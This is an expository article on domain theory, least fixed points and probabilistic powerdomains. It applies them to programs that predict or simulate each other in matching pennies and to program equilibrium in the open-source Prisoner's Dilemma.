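# Probabilistic powerdomains and fixed points for modeling self-referential agents

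## Why programs that predict each other need fixed points

Domain theory is a branch of mathematics that gives meaning to recursive programs, whose definitions refer to themselves. Dana Scott created it in 1969, and it became a standard foundation for the semantics of programming languages. It treats a recursive definition as an equation, x = f(x), and takes one particular solution as the program's meaning. Any solution is a *fixed point* of f, a value that f leaves unchanged. A later extension, the probabilistic powerdomain, covers programs that make random choices.

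Equations of the same form arise when programs predict each other. If program A chooses its move by predicting what program B will do, and B chooses by predicting what A will do, then each program's behaviour is a function of the other's, and describing either one requires solving for both.

### Matching pennies between two programs

In matching pennies, two players each choose Heads or Tails. The first player wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins it if they differ. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers what happens when both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and each has the other's source code.

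Suppose A, the first player, runs B's code to predict B's move and then plays the same move, while B runs A's code and plays the opposite of A's move. Each strategy is right for its player if its prediction is correct. But A starts by running a copy of B, which starts by running a copy of A, and so on forever, so neither program ever makes a move.

A cleverer predictor than brute simulation would not solve the problem. Suppose A and B always predict each other correctly, A copies B's move, and B plays the opposite of A's. If A plays Heads, B plays Tails, so A must play Tails, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out A playing Tails. No pair of definite moves is consistent with both programs, however they make their predictions.

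Endless simulation is a separate problem from inconsistency. If B copies A's move instead of reversing it, Heads–Heads and Tails–Tails are both consistent, but two programs that simulate each other still run forever.

Economists and computer scientists study such contests as *program games*, or open-source games. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines these as games in which each player submits a program that takes the opponent's source code as input and returns an action. It defines a *program equilibrium* as a set of programs from which no player gains by switching alone. Work in this field usually needs every program to return something. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) restrict players to a "mutually halting" set, in which every program terminates on every other as input. They focus on programs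 that search for proofs about their opponents, because programs that naively simulate each other can recurse forever. The restriction is sensible for their purposes, but it excludes A and B, so we still need a way to describe what those two programs do when they meet.

### The diagonal argument

No program can predict every other program and always halt. The proof is a version of the argument that Alan Turing used for the halting problem.

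The argument relies on Kleene's recursion theorem. We number all programs and write φₑ for the function that program number e computes. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (Higuchi, 2025) states that for every computable rule f that turns any program number into a program number, some e satisfies φₑ = φ_f(e). Programs e and f(e) compute the same function, though their code may be quite different. If f inserts the number it is given into a fixed program as data, the theorem yields a program that behaves as if it had access to its own source code. The same method gives two programs access to each other's code, so the set-up of the pennies game is legitimate.

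Now let P be any program that halts on every source text and returns Heads or Tails as its prediction. Build a program D that does three things:

1. obtain its own source text, d;
2. run P on d;
3. return the opposite of P's prediction.

D halts because P does, and P is wrong about D. So for every predictor that always halts, there is a program that also always halts and that the predictor gets wrong. D is a simple program, just P with a reversal at the end, so a predictor fails even on a program that differs from it by a line or two. Program B in the pennies game has the same design.

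More computing power does not remove the difficulty. Fallenstein and colleagues observe that a machine with a halting oracle (a hypothetical device that correctly answers whether any ordinary program halts) can predict ordinary programs, but cannot in general predict another machine with the same oracle, because the contrarian program can use the oracle too. They also cite the economist Ken Binmore, who argued in 1987 that a universal machine can predict its opponents perfectly, but not while taking part in the game itself.

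The category theorist William Lawvere found the common core of all such arguments, and his version shows which assumptions can be changed to avoid the contradiction. Abramsky and Zvesper (2010) give it for sets in *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler*. Let V be a set of possible answers and X a set of texts, and let g(x)(y) be the answer that text x gives about text y. Suppose that every function from X to V is g(x) for some x. Then every function α from V to V has a fixed point. To prove this, let p(y) = α(g(y)(y)). By assumption, p = g(x) for some x, so g(x)(x) = p(x) = α(g(x)(x)), and g(x)(x) is a fixed point of α. It follows that if some function from V to V has no fixed point, the functions g(x) cannot include every function from X to V. This is the case when V = {Heads, Tails}, because the map that swaps Heads and Tails has no fixed point.

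One solution is to enlarge V until the swap has a fixed point, and there are two natural ways to do this. Domain theory adds a third answer, "nothing yet", which the swap leaves unchanged. Game theory adds probabilities, so the swap leaves a fair coin flip unchanged. Almost everything that follows depends on the difference between these two enlargements.

### Ordering answers by information

The symbol ⊥, pronounced "bottom", stands for a computation that has not yet answered and may never do so. The possible states of a player in matching pennies are then ⊥, Heads and Tails. We order these states by information, so x ≤ y means that y contains all the information in x and perhaps more. In this order, ⊥ lies below both Heads and Tails, which are incomparable with each other. *Is there any trouble with the probabilistic powerdomain monad?* (Goubault-Larrecq, 2024) illustrates the order with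 a crossword, where a half-filled grid lies below every grid that extends it and a completed grid has nothing above it.

A second example, with more structure, is the set of all finite and infinite strings of bits, where s ≤ t when s is an initial segment of t. The empty string is ⊥. As a program prints bits one after another, its output moves up in this order. If it never stops printing, its full output is an infinite string, which is the least upper bound of the finite strings printed along the way.

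Domain theory requires such increasing sequences to have limits. The definitions here follow Abramsky and Jung's *Domain Theory* (1994), the standard reference. A subset of a partially ordered set is *directed* if it is non-empty and any two of its members have an upper bound inside it, so its members are consistent with each other. The set {⊥, Heads} is directed, but {Heads, Tails} is not, because nothing lies above both. A *dcpo*, short for directed-complete partial order, is a partially ordered set in which every directed subset has a least upper bound. Every finite partial order is a dcpo, including the three-point order. The bit strings also form a dcpo, but only because they include the infinite strings. The finite strings 0, 00, 000 and so on have no upper bound among finite strings.

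The relevant maps between dcpos are the *Scott-continuous* ones. Such a map preserves order, so more information about the input never retracts anything about the output. It also preserves least upper bounds of directed sets, so the output on an infinite input is the limit of the outputs on its finite parts. Preserving order does not guarantee this second property. For example, the map that sends the infinite string 000… to "yes" and every other string to ⊥ preserves order, but it sends each of 0, 00, 000, … to ⊥ and their limit to "yes". A program computing this map would have to inspect infinitely many bits before outputting "yes". Scott-continuous maps need not send ⊥ to ⊥. As Taylor explains in *Practical Foundations of Mathematics*, a program may ignore its input, as a player that always plays Heads does, and then it terminates even when the input never arrives.

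Continuity can also be understood in terms of observation. A set U of elements is *Scott-open* if it is closed upwards and if every directed set whose least upper bound lies in U has a member in U. Following the computer scientist M. B. Smyth, *Constructive and Predicative Locale Theory in Univalent Foundations* (2026) treats Scott-open sets as the finitely verifiable properties of a computation. In the three-point order, {Heads} is open because, if the program outputs Heads, an observer who waits long enough will see it. The set {⊥} is not open, because no finite wait confirms that a program will never answer. Among bit strings, "contains a 1" is open, while "consists of infinitely many zeros" is not. *Borel and Hausdorff Hierarchies in Topological Spaces of Choquet Games* (2013) describes the open sets of this order as the unions of sets of the form "every string that begins with s", for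 finite s. A map between dcpos is Scott-continuous exactly when, for every open set of outputs, the inputs that map into it also form an open set. Whatever an observer can confirm about the output in finite time therefore depends on something that the observer could confirm about the input in finite time.

A further condition ties dcpos more closely to computation. An element x *approximates* y if every directed set whose least upper bound is at or above y already contains something at or above x. In other words, no process can reach y without first reaching or passing x. A *continuous domain* is a dcpo in which every element is the directed limit of the elements that approximate it. The bit strings form a continuous domain, since an infinite string is the limit of its finite prefixes and every route to it passes through each of them. Abramsky and Jung give an example of a dcpo that is not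 continuous. It consists of two endless ascending chains, a₀ < a₁ < … and b₀ < b₁ < …, with a single point above both. No aₙ approximates that point, because the b chain has the point as its least upper bound but contains nothing at or above aₙ. No bₙ approximates it either, for the same reason. The top point is therefore a limit, but no element below it serves as a partial description of it. This failure matters later, when the question is which spaces of probabilities and strategies are continuous.

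### The least fixed point

**Theorem.** Let D be a dcpo with a least element ⊥, and let f be a Scott-continuous map from D to D. Then f has a least fixed point, and it is the least upper bound of the chain ⊥, f(⊥), f(f(⊥)), …

*Proof.* Put x₀ = ⊥ and xₙ₊₁ = f(xₙ). Since ⊥ is least, x₀ ≤ x₁. Apply f to both sides: f preserves order, so x₁ ≤ x₂, and repetition gives xₙ ≤ xₙ₊₁ for every n. The xₙ therefore form a chain. A chain is directed, so it has a least upper bound x. By continuity f(x) is the least upper bound of the elements f(xₙ), which are x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. This is the old chain without its first member ⊥, and dropping ⊥ does not alter the least upper bound. So f(x) = x. Now let y be any fixed point of f. Then ⊥ ≤ y, and n applications of f give xₙ ≤ y. Hence y is an upper bound of the chain, and x, the least one, lies at or below y. ∎

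Textbooks often credit the theorem to Kleene. Its classic use is to explain a definition such as the factorial: "the factorial of 0 is 1, and the factorial of n + 1 is n + 1 times the factorial of n". The unknown here is a whole function, so the relevant dcpo consists of partial functions on the natural numbers, with ⊥ wherever a function has no value yet. One function lies below another if it does so at every input. Higuchi works the example through. Define Φ(f) as the function with value 1 at 0 and value (n + 1) · f(n) at n + 1, where a product with ⊥ is ⊥. Starting from the function with no values at all, repeated application of Φ produces this:

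| Stage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₀ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| f₁ = Φ(f₀) | 1 | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| f₂ = Φ(f₁) | 1 | 1 | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| f₃ = Φ(f₂) | 1 | 1 | 2 | ⊥ | ⊥ |
| f₄ = Φ(f₃) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 | ⊥ |

Stage k has the correct value at every input below k and ⊥ elsewhere. Each stage allows one more layer of recursive calls than the last. The factorial function is the least upper bound of all the stages, though no single stage equals it. Taking this bound gives the circular definition a meaning without circularity.

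In the pennies game, the state is a pair (a, b) of elements of the three-point order, and the two programs together define the map f(a, b) = (b, swap(a)), where swap exchanges Heads and Tails and leaves ⊥ alone. The chain starts at (⊥, ⊥), which f maps to itself, so (⊥, ⊥) is the least fixed point. It is also the only one, which fits the earlier findings that the simulation runs forever and that no definite pair of moves is consistent. If B ignores A and always plays Tails, the map becomes f(a, b) = (b, Tails) and the chain is (⊥, ⊥), (⊥, Tails), (Tails, Tails), so A's simulation of B succeeds one step after B has moved.

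With two copiers the map is f(a, b) = (b, a), which has three fixed points: (⊥, ⊥), (Heads, Heads) and (Tails, Tails). The theorem gives the least one, (⊥, ⊥). This describes the programs correctly, since two programs that simulate each other never produce a move. Computer scientists have proved that, for suitable languages, the least fixed point always agrees with the result of running the program. Goubault-Larrecq presents the case of PCF, a small functional language in which the meaning of a recursive definition is a least fixed point. The meaning of a PCF program is the number n exactly when the machine running it halts with n. Any fixed point above the least one therefore contains answers that no execution produces. The theorem does not settle whether execution is the right standard for agents that reason about each other without simulating each other.

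The proof needs the order because repeatedly applying a function does not always lead to a fixed point, even when one exists. *Probabilistic Programming* (Katoen, 2018) gives two numerical examples. Repeatedly applying x/2 + 1/x, starting from 1, gives 3/2, 17/12 and so on, approaching the square root of 2. Repeatedly applying 13x/4 − 3x²/2 from the same start gives values that end up alternating between roughly 1.07 and 1.76, although the function has a fixed point at 1.5. In a dcpo, iteration from ⊥ cannot oscillate, because each step only adds information to the one before.

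The Scott-continuous maps from D to D form a dcpo. In the second part of the theorem, Abramsky and Jung prove that the operation taking each map to its least fixed point is Scott-continuous on this dcpo. So finite information about the solution depends only on finite information about the equation, which is useful when the equation is an opponent's program.

The theorem does not guarantee a unique solution, as the copiers show. The iteration it supplies eventually reveals every piece of information in the least fixed point, but it cannot in general certify that an entry still at ⊥ will stay there, because a method that did so would decide the halting problem. When the programs toss coins, the least fixed point may assign the possible moves a total probability below one.

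### Two theorems with different demands

The Knaster–Tarski theorem assumes less about the map but more about the space, which must be a complete lattice. A *complete lattice* is a partially ordered set in which every subset, directed or not, has a least upper bound. It follows that every subset also has a greatest lower bound. The subsets of any set form a complete lattice under inclusion, and so do the numbers from 0 to 1 in their usual order. The three-point order is not a complete lattice, because Heads and Tails have no common upper bound.

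**Theorem (Knaster–Tarski).** Every order-preserving map f on a complete lattice has a least fixed point and a greatest fixed point. The least fixed point is the greatest lower bound of {x : f(x) ≤ x}, and the greatest fixed point is the least upper bound of {x : x ≤ f(x)}.

Without continuity, iterating from the least element may not reach a fixed point. Take the natural numbers in their usual order, and add a point ω above them all and a point ω + 1 above that. Let f send each n to n + 1, and send both ω and ω + 1 to ω + 1. This map preserves order, and the iterates from 0 have limit ω. But ω is not a fixed point, and the only fixed point, ω + 1, lies beyond that limit. The theorem's formula still gives the correct answer, but it takes a bound over a set that may be infinite and that no one may know how to search. The fixed point also need not be unique. One of Higuchi's examples reduces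 to the equations x = y and y = x over the two values 0 < 1, with least solution (0, 0) and greatest solution (1, 1). If 1 stands for cooperation, this is the pair of copiers again, and the theorem gives both the worst and the best consistent outcomes but doesn't determine which one occurs.

Knaster–Tarski does require the map to preserve order. Suppose a player's state is the probability p of Heads, a number from 0 to 1 ordered as usual. Reversing a prediction sends p to 1 − p, which does not preserve order, so the theorem does not apply. The map still has a fixed point at 1/2. Guaranteeing fixed points for maps like this one requires a theorem about the shape of the space instead of its order.

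**Theorem (Kakutani).** Let K be a non-empty, compact and convex set in a finite-dimensional space. Let F assign to each point x of K a non-empty, convex subset F(x) of K, and let F have a closed graph. Then some x in K satisfies x ∈ F(x).

In finite dimensions *compact* means closed and bounded, and a *convex* set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. F has a *closed graph* if, whenever points xₙ converge to x, points yₙ converge to y and each yₙ belongs to F(xₙ), the limit y belongs to F(x). The values of F are sets because a player may be indifferent. In matching pennies, let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second player choose Heads. If q is above 1/2, the first player's best reply is p = 1; if q is below 1/2, it is p = 0; at exactly 1/2, every p from 0 to 1 does equally well. The second player's best replies are the reverse. K is the square of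 all pairs (p, q), and F(p, q) is the set of pairs of best replies. The conditions hold, so a fixed point exists, namely (1/2, 1/2), the Nash equilibrium. Convexity matters at the tie, because there would be no fixed point if an indifferent player could choose only 0 or 1. A reflective oracle answers infinitely many questions, some of them at random, so Fallenstein and colleagues use Ky Fan's 1952 extension of the theorem to infinite-dimensional spaces to prove that their oracles exist.

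Kakutani's theorem gives neither a chain of approximations nor a formula for the fixed point. Iteration is little help even in this small game. If both players start on Heads and each replies to the other's last move, play cycles forever through Heads–Heads, Heads–Tails, Tails–Tails and Tails–Heads. Finding the fixed point therefore requires a separate method. There is also no order on K, so there is no least solution to choose when there are several. For two players who copy each other, the equations are p = q and q = p, and every pair of equal probabilities solves them. For example, both players could always play Heads, toss a fair coin, or play Heads with probability 0.37.

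## Valuations and the probabilistic powerdomain

A program that tosses coins has no single output, so we need an order on probability distributions over outputs, in which higher again means more information. For the least fixed point theorem to apply, the space of distributions must also be a dcpo with a least element. The *probabilistic powerdomain* is such a space. Its elements, the *continuous valuations*, assign probabilities only to Scott-open sets, and the total probability may be less than one.

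### Measuring only what can be observed

Let D be a dcpo. A continuous valuation ν on D assigns to each Scott-open set U a number ν(U) between 0 and 1, its *mass*, such that:

1. ν(∅) = 0;
2. if U ⊆ V, then ν(U) ≤ ν(V);
3. ν(U) + ν(V) = ν(U ∪ V) + ν(U ∩ V);
4. if a family of open sets is directed under inclusion, the mass of its union is the least upper bound of the masses of its members.

*Finite-valuation approximable structures* (Chen, Kou and Lyu, 2026) describes the third condition, *modularity*, as the finite-additivity law in a form suited to open sets. When U and V are disjoint, it is the rule that the probabilities of exclusive events add. It avoids complements because the complement of an open set is usually not open.

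The fourth condition links the probability of an infinite process to its finite stages. For example, it requires a program's probability of halting to be the limit of its probabilities of halting within n steps. The first three conditions don't guarantee this. If the only events were "the program halts within n steps" for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, together with their union, "the program halts", those conditions would allow each of the former to have probability 0 and the union to have probability 1.

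The first probabilistic semantics of this kind measured many more sets. In 1980 Nasser Saheb-Djahromi used probability measures on the *Borel sets* of a dcpo, the sets generated from the open sets by complements and countable unions. Dexter Kozen worked with abstract measure spaces at about the same time. In *The probabilistic powerdomain for stably compact spaces*, Alvarez-Manilla, Jung and Keimel (2004) recount this history and argue that, computationally, it makes sense to measure only observable sets. Mathematicians already had the notion of a valuation, and in *A probabilistic powerdomain of evaluations*, Jones and Plotkin (1989) based what became the standard construction on it.

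On continuous domains, measuring only the open sets loses no information. *Valuation (measure theory)*, an entry in the online mathematics wiki nLab, states that on a class of spaces that includes these domains, every continuous valuation with finite total mass extends to exactly one suitably regular Borel measure. In the bit-string example, the set containing only the infinite string 000… is not open. But 000… is the only string that belongs to all the open sets "begins with n zeros", so its probability must be the limit of theirs. For a program that prints fair coin flips forever, these probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so 000… has probability 0. The valuation therefore determines the probability of 000…, although no finite observation could confirm that string.

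### Point masses and the order on valuations

A program that always outputs x corresponds to the *point mass* δₓ, which assigns 1 to the open sets that contain x and 0 to the others. A *simple valuation* is a finite weighted sum of point masses r₁δₓ₁ + … + rₖδₓₖ, with non-negative weights that add up to at most one. Its value on an open set is the total weight of the points xᵢ in that set.

On a finite partial order, every valuation ν is simple. *The Troublesome Probabilistic Powerdomain* (Jung and Tix, 1998) gives its weight at x as ν(↑x) − ν(↑x \ {x}), where ↑x is the set of elements at or above x. This is the probability of getting at least as far as x minus the probability of getting strictly further.

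For valuations μ and ν, μ ≤ ν means that μ(U) ≤ ν(U) for every Scott-open set U, so every observable property is at least as probable under ν as under μ. For point masses, δₓ ≤ δᵧ exactly when x ≤ y, so the order on valuations extends the original order.

V≤1(D) is the set of all continuous valuations on D in this order, and V1(D) is the subset with total mass exactly one. Both are dcpos, with least upper bounds of directed families computed separately on each open set. V≤1(D) has a least element, the valuation that is 0 everywhere. V1(D) has one, δ⊥, if D has a bottom element. Without a bottom, V1(D) may have no useful order. For example, if D consists of two unordered moves {Heads, Tails}, raising the probability of one move lowers the probability of the other, so no two different distributions are comparable. V1(D) then has no least element from which to start the iteration in the least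 fixed point theorem.

### The two-outcome case

The space V≤1({Heads, Tails}) can be drawn as a triangle. The open sets of {Heads, Tails} are ∅, {Heads}, {Tails} and {Heads, Tails}. Let h and t be the masses of {Heads} and {Tails}. By modularity, the mass of {Heads, Tails} is h + t, so a valuation is a pair (h, t) of non-negative numbers with h + t ≤ 1. These pairs fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). One pair lies below another exactly when it is no larger in either coordinate, since the comparison for h + t then follows.

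The missing mass, 1 − h − t, is the probability that the program never answers. Four simple programs occupy these positions:

| Program | h | t | Missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never answers | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tosses a fair coin, then plays Heads or loops forever | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Tosses a fair coin and plays the result | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Always plays Heads | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first program lies below the second, which lies below the third. The program that always plays Heads lies above the first two but is incomparable with the fair coin. The ordinary probability distributions form the edge h + t = 1, and every point on that edge is maximal because no mass remains to add.

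Two valuations inside the triangle are not always compatible. For example, (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.4) have the least upper bound (0.5, 0.4), but (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6) have no upper bound, since a valuation above both would need a total mass of at least 1.2.

The triangle is also V1 of the three-point order {⊥, Heads, Tails}. That order has one further open set, the whole space, because an upward-closed set containing ⊥ contains everything. A valuation in V1 must give the whole space mass 1, so h and t again determine it, and the additional open set never affects a comparison. The missing mass, 1 − h − t, now sits at ⊥. Goubault-Larrecq (2020) proves in *Probabilistic Powerdomains and Quasi-Continuous Domains* that, for any space with a least element ⊥, removing ⊥ turns V1 of the space into V≤1 of what remains, and the inverse map puts all missing mass back at ⊥. The paper credits the idea to Abbas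 Edalat. We can therefore record non-termination either as lost mass or as mass at ⊥. Using V≤1 on the three-point order would allow both, so the same non-terminating program could appear as δ⊥ or as the zero valuation.

This space contains both additions that gave the swap of Heads and Tails a fixed point. "Nothing yet" is the corner (0, 0), and the fair coin is (1/2, 1/2). On the triangle, the swap sends (h, t) to (t, h), which preserves the order. The map from p to 1 − p did not preserve the order because a higher probability of Heads counted as more information, while a higher probability of Tails did not.

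The order also determines what an observer can confirm about a random program. Goubault-Larrecq notes that, on a continuous domain D, the Scott-open sets of V≤1(D) are generated by conditions of the form "U has mass greater than r", where U is an open set and r is a number. An observer can therefore confirm only lower bounds on probabilities and what follows from them. For example, an observer can confirm that h is below 0.6 by confirming that t exceeds 0.4, but no finite computation of lower bounds can confirm that h is exactly 1/2.

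### The splitting lemma

Checking μ ≤ ν from the definition means comparing the two valuations on every open set, of which there may be infinitely many. For simple valuations, a lemma of Claire Jones reduces this to a finite problem about moving mass.

**Splitting lemma.** Let μ have weights rₘ at finitely many points m of a continuous domain, and let ν have weights sₙ at finitely many points n. Then μ ≤ ν exactly when there are numbers tₘₙ ≥ 0 such that

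- each source sends out all its mass: for every m, the sum of tₘₙ over n is rₘ;
- no target receives too much: for every n, the sum of tₘₙ over m is at most sₙ;
- mass moves only upwards: if tₘₙ > 0, then m ≤ n.

For an example, take the non-empty bit strings, ordered by extension. A program prints random bits. At some moment it has printed "0" with probability 0.5, "1" with probability 0.3 and nothing with probability 0.2. Later it has printed "00" with probability 0.2, "01" with 0.4, just "1" with 0.1, "11" with 0.2, and still nothing with 0.1. The two valuations are

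μ = 0.5 δ₀ + 0.3 δ₁ and ν = 0.2 δ₀₀ + 0.4 δ₀₁ + 0.1 δ₁ + 0.2 δ₁₁.

The following plan shows that μ ≤ ν:

| | to 00 | to 01 | to 1 | to 11 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | – | – | 0.5 |
| From 1 | – | – | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| New mass | – | 0.1 | – | – | 0.1 |
| Weight in ν | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The plan is not unique. We could instead move 0.1 from "0" to "00" and 0.4 to "01", and add the new 0.1 at "00". A valuation with more total mass than μ need not lie above μ. For example, 0.4 δ₀₀ + 0.5 δ₁₁ also has total mass 0.9, but it assigns only 0.4 to the strings that begin with 0, while μ assigns them 0.5. The remaining 0.1 cannot move to "11" because "11" does not extend "0".

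One direction of the lemma is easy, because open sets are closed upwards. Moving mass upwards never takes it out of an open set, and adding mass never lowers any value. For the other direction, we need to construct a plan. Jung and Tix consider all partial plans, which move mass only upwards and may leave some of it at its source. These form a compact set, so one of them moves the greatest total amount. Suppose that even this plan leaves mass at a source m₀. Collect the targets above m₀, then the sources that already send mass to those targets, then the targets above those sources, and so on. If all the collected targets were full, some open set containing the collected points would have more mass under μ than under ν, contrary to assumption. So at least one collected target has room. A chain of sources and targets leads from m₀ to it, and each source along the chain can send slightly more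 to the next target and slightly less to the previous one. Every other source still sends the same total, but m₀ sends more, which contradicts the choice of plan.

When both valuations have total mass one, no new mass can enter, so every target must receive exactly its weight. *A Cartesian Closed Category for Random Variables* (Di Gianantonio and Edalat, 2024) states the lemma in this form. To put the example in this form, we place the missing mass at the empty string and move the new 0.1 from there to "01".

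### Approximation by simple valuations

Jones proved that if D is a continuous domain, then so is V≤1(D), and that the simple valuations form a basis for it. By a second version of the splitting lemma, a simple valuation μ approximates a simple valuation ν exactly when there is a transport plan from μ to ν that sends mass from a point m to a point n only if m approximates n, and that gives each point it reaches strictly less mass than ν does.

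In the triangle, this means (0.49, 0.49) approximates the fair coin but (0.5, 0.49) does not. The fair coin is the limit of the pairs (0.5 − ε, 0.5 − ε) as ε shrinks to 0, and none of these pairs has a first coordinate as high as 0.5.

The theorem matters more when the outputs are infinite. Let ν be the valuation of endless fair coin flips, which gives mass 2⁻ᵏ to the set of strings that begin with any particular k bits. No finite collection of point masses equals ν. But for each n, let μₙ spread a total mass of 1 − 2⁻ⁿ equally over the 2ⁿ strings of length n. Going from μₙ to μₙ₊₁ splits the mass at each string equally between its two extensions and adds a little more, so the μₙ form a chain, and its limit is ν. The total mass of μₙ must be below one for μₙ to approximate ν, because the valuations (1 − ε)ν also converge to ν as ε shrinks, and none of them lies above a valuation with total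 mass one. In V1, the corresponding approximations put the remaining mass at ⊥.

Chen and colleagues note that the construction also preserves countable bases. If a countable set of elements can approximate everything in D, then simple valuations at those elements with rational weights can approximate everything in V≤1(D). Each such valuation is a finite list of points and fractions, which a program can store and compare. However, the space of Scott-continuous maps between two continuous domains need not be continuous.

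### Expected values

A payoff assigns a number to each outcome. Let f be a Scott-continuous map from D to the numbers from 0 to 1. Its integral with respect to a valuation ν is given by the *layer-cake formula*:

∫ f dν = ∫₀¹ ν({x : f(x) > s}) ds.

The right-hand side is an ordinary integral over the height s. At each height, we measure the set of outcomes whose payoff exceeds s. This set is open because f is Scott-continuous, so ν assigns it a mass.

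Suppose a program plays Heads with probability 0.5, plays Tails with probability 0.3 and otherwise never answers, and that Heads pays 1 while Tails pays 0.4. For thresholds below 0.4, both payoffs exceed the threshold, so the mass is 0.8. For thresholds from 0.4 up to 1, only the payoff for Heads does, so the mass is 0.5. The integral is therefore 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.62. The usual weighted sum, 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4, gives the same answer, since the 0.2 probability of never answering contributes nothing to either calculation.

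Game payoffs of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss must be rescaled to 1 and 0 before the formula applies. Because of how the integral treats missing mass, a program that never answers then earns the same as one that loses. An analyst who wants non-termination to earn something between a loss and a win must add that separately. A Scott-continuous payoff cannot reward non-termination above an answer, because it must preserve order.

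The integral is linear and, as *Semitopological Barycentric Algebras* (2025) records, Scott-continuous in both the payoff and the valuation. More information about the program therefore never lowers the expected payoff, and the expected payoffs from successive approximations converge to the exact value. Since the payoff that is 1 on an open set U and 0 elsewhere has integral ν(U), one valuation lies below another exactly when it gives no payoff a higher expected value.

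### Sampling and then continuing

Programs usually sample a value and then use it to decide what to do next. We can describe the second stage by a Scott-continuous map k from D to V≤1(E), which assigns to each intermediate value x the valuation k(x) of final outputs. If ν describes the first stage, the whole program has the valuation

k†(ν)(U) = ∫ k(x)(U) dν(x).

In words, the probability of ending in U is the expected value, over x, of the probability of reaching U from x. Jones and Plotkin used this operation, together with the point masses, to give meaning to probabilistic programs.

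The first stage, from the payoff example, has masses 0.5 for Heads and 0.3 for Tails. If it produces Heads, the second stage plays Heads with probability 0.8 and otherwise loops. If it produces Tails, the second stage tosses a fair coin and plays the result. The final probability of Heads is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55, and that of Tails is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The missing mass grows from 0.2 to 0.3. The first stage produces no value with probability 0.2, and the loop in the second stage adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

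Point masses and this operation obey three laws, which make the construction a *monad*:

- producing x with certainty and then continuing with k is the same as running k(x);
- sampling a value and then returning it unchanged leaves the valuation as it was;
- in a program with three stages, grouping the first two together gives the same result as grouping the last two.

The laws do not state that two independent samples may be drawn in either order, which needs a separate proof.

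The same operation averages over uncertainty about a distribution. Suppose a program faces one of two opponents with equal probability, one with valuation (0.9, 0.1) and the other with (0.2, 0.6). This uncertainty is represented by a valuation on V≤1({Heads, Tails}) with weight 1/2 at each of the two points. Sampling an opponent and then running it gives (0.55, 0.35). The two original valuations can't be recovered from this average, so a program that needs to respond differently to each opponent must keep the valuation on valuations.

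Sampling followed by continuation is Scott-continuous in both the first stage and the second. A recursive program that tosses coins therefore defines a Scott-continuous map on a space of valuations, or on a space of functions into one, and the least fixed point theorem gives the program a meaning. A small example comes from Jia, Lindenhovius and colleagues, in *Commutative Monads for Probabilistic Programming Languages*. Their program tosses a fair coin, halts on one result and starts again on the other. Only one output is possible, so its valuation is a single number p, the probability of halting, and the definition of the program gives

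p = 1/2 + p/2.

Applying the right-hand side repeatedly, starting from 0, gives 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, with least upper bound 1. The nth number is the probability that the program halts within n tosses. The program halts with probability 1, even though no fixed number of tosses is always enough.

The calculation agrees with the program's execution, and this holds for whole languages. In *Probabilistic Non-Determinism*, Jones (1990) proved that the powerdomain semantics of a probabilistic language is equivalent to a step-by-step description of its execution. Jia and colleagues proved a strong form of the result for a language with recursive types, using versions of the powerdomain that coincide with V≤1 on continuous domains. In their semantics, a program's meaning is a possibly infinite weighted sum of the values it can return, where each value's weight is the probability that execution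 produces it.

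## What the least fixed point says about programs that simulate each other

Two programs that run each other's code form one recursive program. If they toss coins, the output of each is a valuation on the available moves. Let μ be the first program's valuation and ν the second's. When every simulation uses fresh coin tosses, the two valuations satisfy

μ = F(ν) and ν = G(μ),

where F and G are Scott-continuous maps that describe how each program responds to the other's output. To find the least fixed point, we start from zero mass for both programs. The first stage contains only the moves that the programs make without simulating anything. The next stage adds the moves that need one layer of simulation, and so on. The limit gives each move the probability with which it occurs when the programs run.

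If F and G both map zero mass to zero mass, the chain never leaves its starting point and neither program ever makes a move. This happens whenever each program waits for the other's move before making its own. If both valuations in the least fixed point have total mass one, there is no other fixed point, because every fixed point lies above the least one and nothing lies strictly above a distribution of mass one on a set of moves. So if a pair of programs has more than one fixed point, at least one of the programs must run forever with positive probability.

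### Program equilibrium

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* uses payoffs of 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

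Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004, showed that cooperation can be stable if the players submit programs that read each other's source code. His program cooperates if the opponent's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies earn 3 each. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects and the first player earns at most 1, so neither gains by switching. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot and traces the idea to earlier papers by J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee.

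CliqueBot only compares texts, so it cannot loop, but its cooperation is fragile. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the two programs defect against each other. Caspar Oesterheld, who works on simulation-based alternatives, gives another example in *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan 2026). Two programmers have the same idea, but one writes "if equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if different, defect, otherwise cooperate", so their programs defect against each other.

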